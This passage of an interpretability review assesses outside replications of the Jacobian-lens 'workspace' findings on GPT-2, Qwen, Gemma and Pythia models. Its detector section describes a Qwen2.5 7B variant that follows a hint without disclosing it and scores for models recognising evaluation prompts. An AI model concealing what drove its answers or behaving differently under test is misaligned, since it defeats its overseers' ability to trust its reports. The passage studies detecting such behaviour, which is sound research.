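If the J-space reflects something general about language models, other models should have one too. The J-lens dictionaries of different language models approximately match after a rotation, and *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* extends the match to vision and video models.

This match could come from the models' unembeddings rather than from a shared workspace. Each J-lens vector starts as a row of the unembedding, and models trained on similar text probably give related words similar rows. The dictionaries could reflect that arrangement whatever the middle layers do. The match with vision models is harder to explain this way, though things that appear together in text often appear together in images too. Comparing the unembeddings alone would show how much of the match depends on the Jacobian.

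*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) compared the arrangement of word vectors across layers in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that processes text and images, as Gurnee and colleagues had done for Sonnet 4.5. It found a broad division between early and late layers. The division appeared with a lens built from one prompt, and the pattern from 100 prompts closely resembled the one from 1,000. This extends one of the original statistics to another model, but that statistic describes the lens rather than how the model uses its contents.

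*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* makes a stronger claim about two looped models. It reports that both show what it calls the full workspace signature, meaning they have content that they can put into words, that responds to interventions, and that appears when a task requires it. However, only models trained with supervision on each pass through the loop could readily report a newly injected concept.

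### Outside replications

Several people have repeated parts of the work on open models, mostly in forum posts and code repositories that nobody has formally reviewed:

| Model | Text used to build the lens | What they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small and medium | 30 passages, later 150 for the small model | Prediction of upcoming tokens | Worse than the logit lens at nearly every layer |
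| GPT-2 medium | 100 passages | Prediction of the next token | Worse than the logit lens until adjusted |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B and 7B, Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Small samples, some from Wikipedia | Six of the main findings | Five reproduced, selectivity not |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 25 passages | Several of the original experiments | Broadly reproduced |
| Qwen2.5 7B | A lens already released online | Detection of hidden behaviour | No clear advantage over counting words |

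The most negative result comes from a self-described beginner's test on GPT-2. A coding error is unlikely to explain it, because the author's lens gave exactly the same output as the logit lens when the identity matrix replaced the Jacobian, and its derivatives matched direct measurements to about one part in a million.

Measured in log-probability, the J-lens's disadvantage was consistently smaller in the larger model, although the author argues that the larger model made the problem worse. In GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters), the disadvantage grew from 5.0 nats (a unit of log-probability) one token ahead to 7.3 nats five tokens ahead. In GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), it was 8 to 9 nats at every distance.

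A separate engineering project also found that the J-lens predicted GPT-2 medium's next token worse than the logit lens did. Its author attributed this to the Jacobian's strongest channels, which favoured grammar and punctuation and had about ten times the gain of the direct path through the model. Adding a multiple of the identity matrix to the Jacobian ($J+\lambda I$) improved the predictions. Some improvement was inevitable, because the mixture approaches the logit lens as $\lambda$ grows. But at layer 12 the mixture scored 0.294, against 0.275 for the logit lens, so the Jacobian may have added useful information. The author warns that the quality results rely on one metric and, in places, only 32 samples.

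**Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2.** *JLence*, a GitHub project, tested four models on a laptop. It reports several near-exact numerical matches, but these appear to be with another informal write-up rather than with Anthropic's figures.

One of its tests asked for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. In Gemma 2 9B, the J-lens ranked "Paris" first by layer 25 of 42, six layers before the logit lens did, with "France" close behind. This shows that the J-lens can find relevant words earlier, but the question isn't a good test of two-step reasoning, because the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and a model could associate the two without first identifying France.

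Swapping the "France" vector for the "China" vector changed the models' answers about capital, language, continent and currency. As a control, the project made the same swap in prompts about Germany, which should not have changed the answers. The control held in Qwen2.5 7B but failed in Qwen2.5 1.5B and Gemma 2 9B, where the capital changed from Berlin to Beijing. Overlap between the vectors for European countries could explain this. If an activation about Germany has a large weight on the "France" vector, the swap will move that weight to the "China" vector.

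*JLence* failed to reproduce selectivity, the finding that interventions affect reports and reasoning but spare routine tasks. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed Gemma 2 9B's answer about the language of a passage, but it also made the model continue the passage in French. The share of continuations in the original language fell from 100 to 24 per cent. Gurnee and colleagues had swapped the vectors only at the question's tokens. If *JLence* swapped them at every token, its test was more demanding, and the result supports the suspicion that Sonnet 4.5 had retrieved the language from the unmodified passage.

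*JLence* also removed 40 fixed directions from Gemma 2 9B, chosen to cover much of the J-space, and compared this with removing random ones:

| Directions removed | Loss on multi-step reasoning | Loss on automatic tasks |
|---|---|---|
| J-space | 35.6% | 17.4% |
| Random | 31.8% | 42.9% |

Removing J-space directions damaged reasoning about as much as removing random directions did, so the author concludes that the effect isn't selective. But removing J-space directions hurt reasoning twice as much as it hurt automatic tasks, while removing random directions hurt automatic tasks more. Gurnee and colleagues would predict a difference in that direction.

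Neither interpretation is well supported. If the control matched only the number of directions, it removed 40 of 3,584 dimensions, or about 1 per cent. A 43 per cent loss from such a small change would suggest that the test was noisy or the model unusually fragile.

Anthropic had sent Nanda an advance draft, but his team fitted its own lens to another company's model, Qwen 3.6 27B. The team used 25 passages of 128 tokens, left out the first four tokens of each, and ended the calculation at the next-to-last layer. It reproduced several experiments, but its swaps on two-hop questions gave less consistent evidence of an unspoken step.

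The team also found single-token Chinese phrases, such as "what does it mean", in Qwen's readout, which the original paper doesn't describe. These phrases appeared when the type of text was unclear, such as at the line break after "the drummer boy marched in line,". Words such as "song" or "poem" followed soon afterwards. The phrases were much less common when the prompt made the genre clear. Pushing the activations away from them made the model worse at recognising the context.

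Nanda calls these results preliminary, and his team chose the published examples by hand. If they hold up, they show that the lens can detect a processing step as well as a topic. They also show how much a finding can depend on the tokenizer. Claude might perform the same step without it appearing in the readout, because English has no single token for "what does it mean".

### The lens as a detector

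Finding plausible words in selected examples is easier than reliably detecting a hidden property. In a comment on Nanda's review, one user described a preregistered test, with criteria fixed in advance, on a version of Qwen2.5 7B that sometimes followed a hint without mentioning it. The user knew which answers had relied on the hint, so the labels didn't depend on an interpretability tool.

The lens scored 0.746 on new data, against 0.690 for a method that uses only word counts from the transcript, giving rarer words more weight. The difference was smaller than the margin the user had set in advance, so the test didn't show that the lens reveals more than the text does.

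As a control, the user gave the same labels to matching prompts without hints. The lens scored 0.591 (interval 0.532 to 0.659), which the user describes as chance. If 0.5 is chance on this measure, the interval lies slightly above it, and the lens may have picked up some irrelevant difference between the prompts. The lens scored 0.620 when the user removed the model's written reasoning and about 0.59 when the user removed random stretches of text, so the activations gave at most a faint signal.

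Donnelly and colleagues had a clearer negative result with their 22 lens scores. Anthropic's own score for test recognition did better. It agreed fairly well with the NLAs, and it fell on all 11 sets of evaluation prompts after Gurnee and colleagues rewrote the prompts to look more like real use, though the drop was statistically significant on only eight.

A score that ranks flagged positions above unflagged ones 85 per cent of the time would still produce many false alarms, because the NLAs flagged only 198 of about 94,000 positions. Such a score might catch 80 per cent of the flagged positions while also selecting 25 per cent of the others, which would give about 160 correct alarms and more than 23,000 false ones. Researchers could still use the lens to decide what to investigate, as Nanda recommends, but they would need to confirm any alarm with another method.

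### Why a replication might fail

A failure on another model could mean that smaller models lack the structure, that the new recipe differed too much from the original, or that the original finding is specific to Claude. The failure on GPT-2 is weak evidence for any of these explanations, because the J-lens was also poor at predicting the next token on Sonnet 4.5. Models as small as GPT-2 may also be unable to answer most two-hop questions, in which case there would be no unspoken step to find. A fair test would use tasks that GPT-2 can do.

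The lens can find relevant unspoken words in small models too. It found the spider in Gemma 3 4B and intermediate concepts in Qwen3-8B. *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models* (2026) reports another effect, which it calls J-space depletion, in Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The effect held in the larger model at all three J-space sizes tested (5, 15 and 25 tokens), but it did not hold at 5 tokens in the smaller model.

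Control over the J-space may depend more on model size. When Gurnee and colleagues told Claude models to think about a concept while copying a sentence, the concept tended to appear in the lens more often in larger models. They don't know whether small models have a workspace as rich as a large model's, a smaller or less reliable one, or none.

Too little text is unlikely to explain a complete failure to find readable concepts. On Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens beat the other lenses with only 10 prompts, and Nanda's team obtained useful results with 25. But early layers may need more. In GPT-2 medium, the error in the averaged Jacobian was about four times as large at layer 4 as at layer 20. Because the error shrank with the square root of the number of prompts, layer 4 would need about 16 times as many for the same accuracy.

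Differences in method are a more serious concern for the selectivity result. *JLence* recommends averaging over eight fragments of 16 tokens when removing directions from Gemma 2 9B, a thousandth of the text Anthropic used. The Gemma test also removed the same directions from every activation, whereas Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position. In a separate test on the Qwen models, *JLence* chose the active vectors for each input. Reasoning didn't collapse in that test either, and removing random directions did at least as much damage. The differences in method therefore can't easily explain all the negative results.

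*JLence* attributes the difference in results to model size, but Claude also has different training data, a different tokenizer and probably a different architecture. The Germany control worked in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and failed in a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, so model family may matter as much as size. Agreement between Haiku, Sonnet and Opus doesn't rule out a peculiarity of Claude, because Anthropic trained all three.

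Anthropic has released its code and the prompts from its main experiments, so researchers could run the same selectivity tests on every size of model in one open family. If selectivity appeared only in the larger models, size would be the likely cause. If it appeared in none of them, including models that match Haiku 4.5 on two-hop questions, the original finding would seem specific to Claude.

### Networks that have learned nothing

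Nobody appears to have published J-lens results for an untrained network or one with shuffled weights, so it is unknown how many of the lens's statistics depend on training.

*The Ignition Index* (2026) comes closest, although it doesn't use the J-lens. It calculates an index of sudden, ignition-like transitions for Pythia models at 19 points in training, starting with the untrained network. In the 410-million-parameter model, the index averaged about 40 before training step 256 and 66 afterwards, so it had already reached 60 per cent of its later value when the network had learned very little. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the index showed no significant change during training.

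A similar test of the J-lens would be straightforward, because Pythia's developers released copies of the models saved throughout training. In a newly initialised transformer, each layer usually adds only a little to the residual stream, so the averaged Jacobian should be close to the identity. The word vectors would then be nearly the same at every layer and wouldn't form separate blocks. If this prediction is right, training must produce the blocks, but it might do so just by making the weights larger.

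Researchers could test this on a network with random weights of the same size as the trained ones, like those Heap and colleagues used for SAEs. Small differences between directions could compound over the layers of such a network too. If random networks also showed a sharp boundary, a high gain in the next layer and about 25 active vectors, none of these would be evidence of a workspace. If these statistics appeared only during training, researchers could check whether they appear at the same time as the ability to answer two-hop questions.
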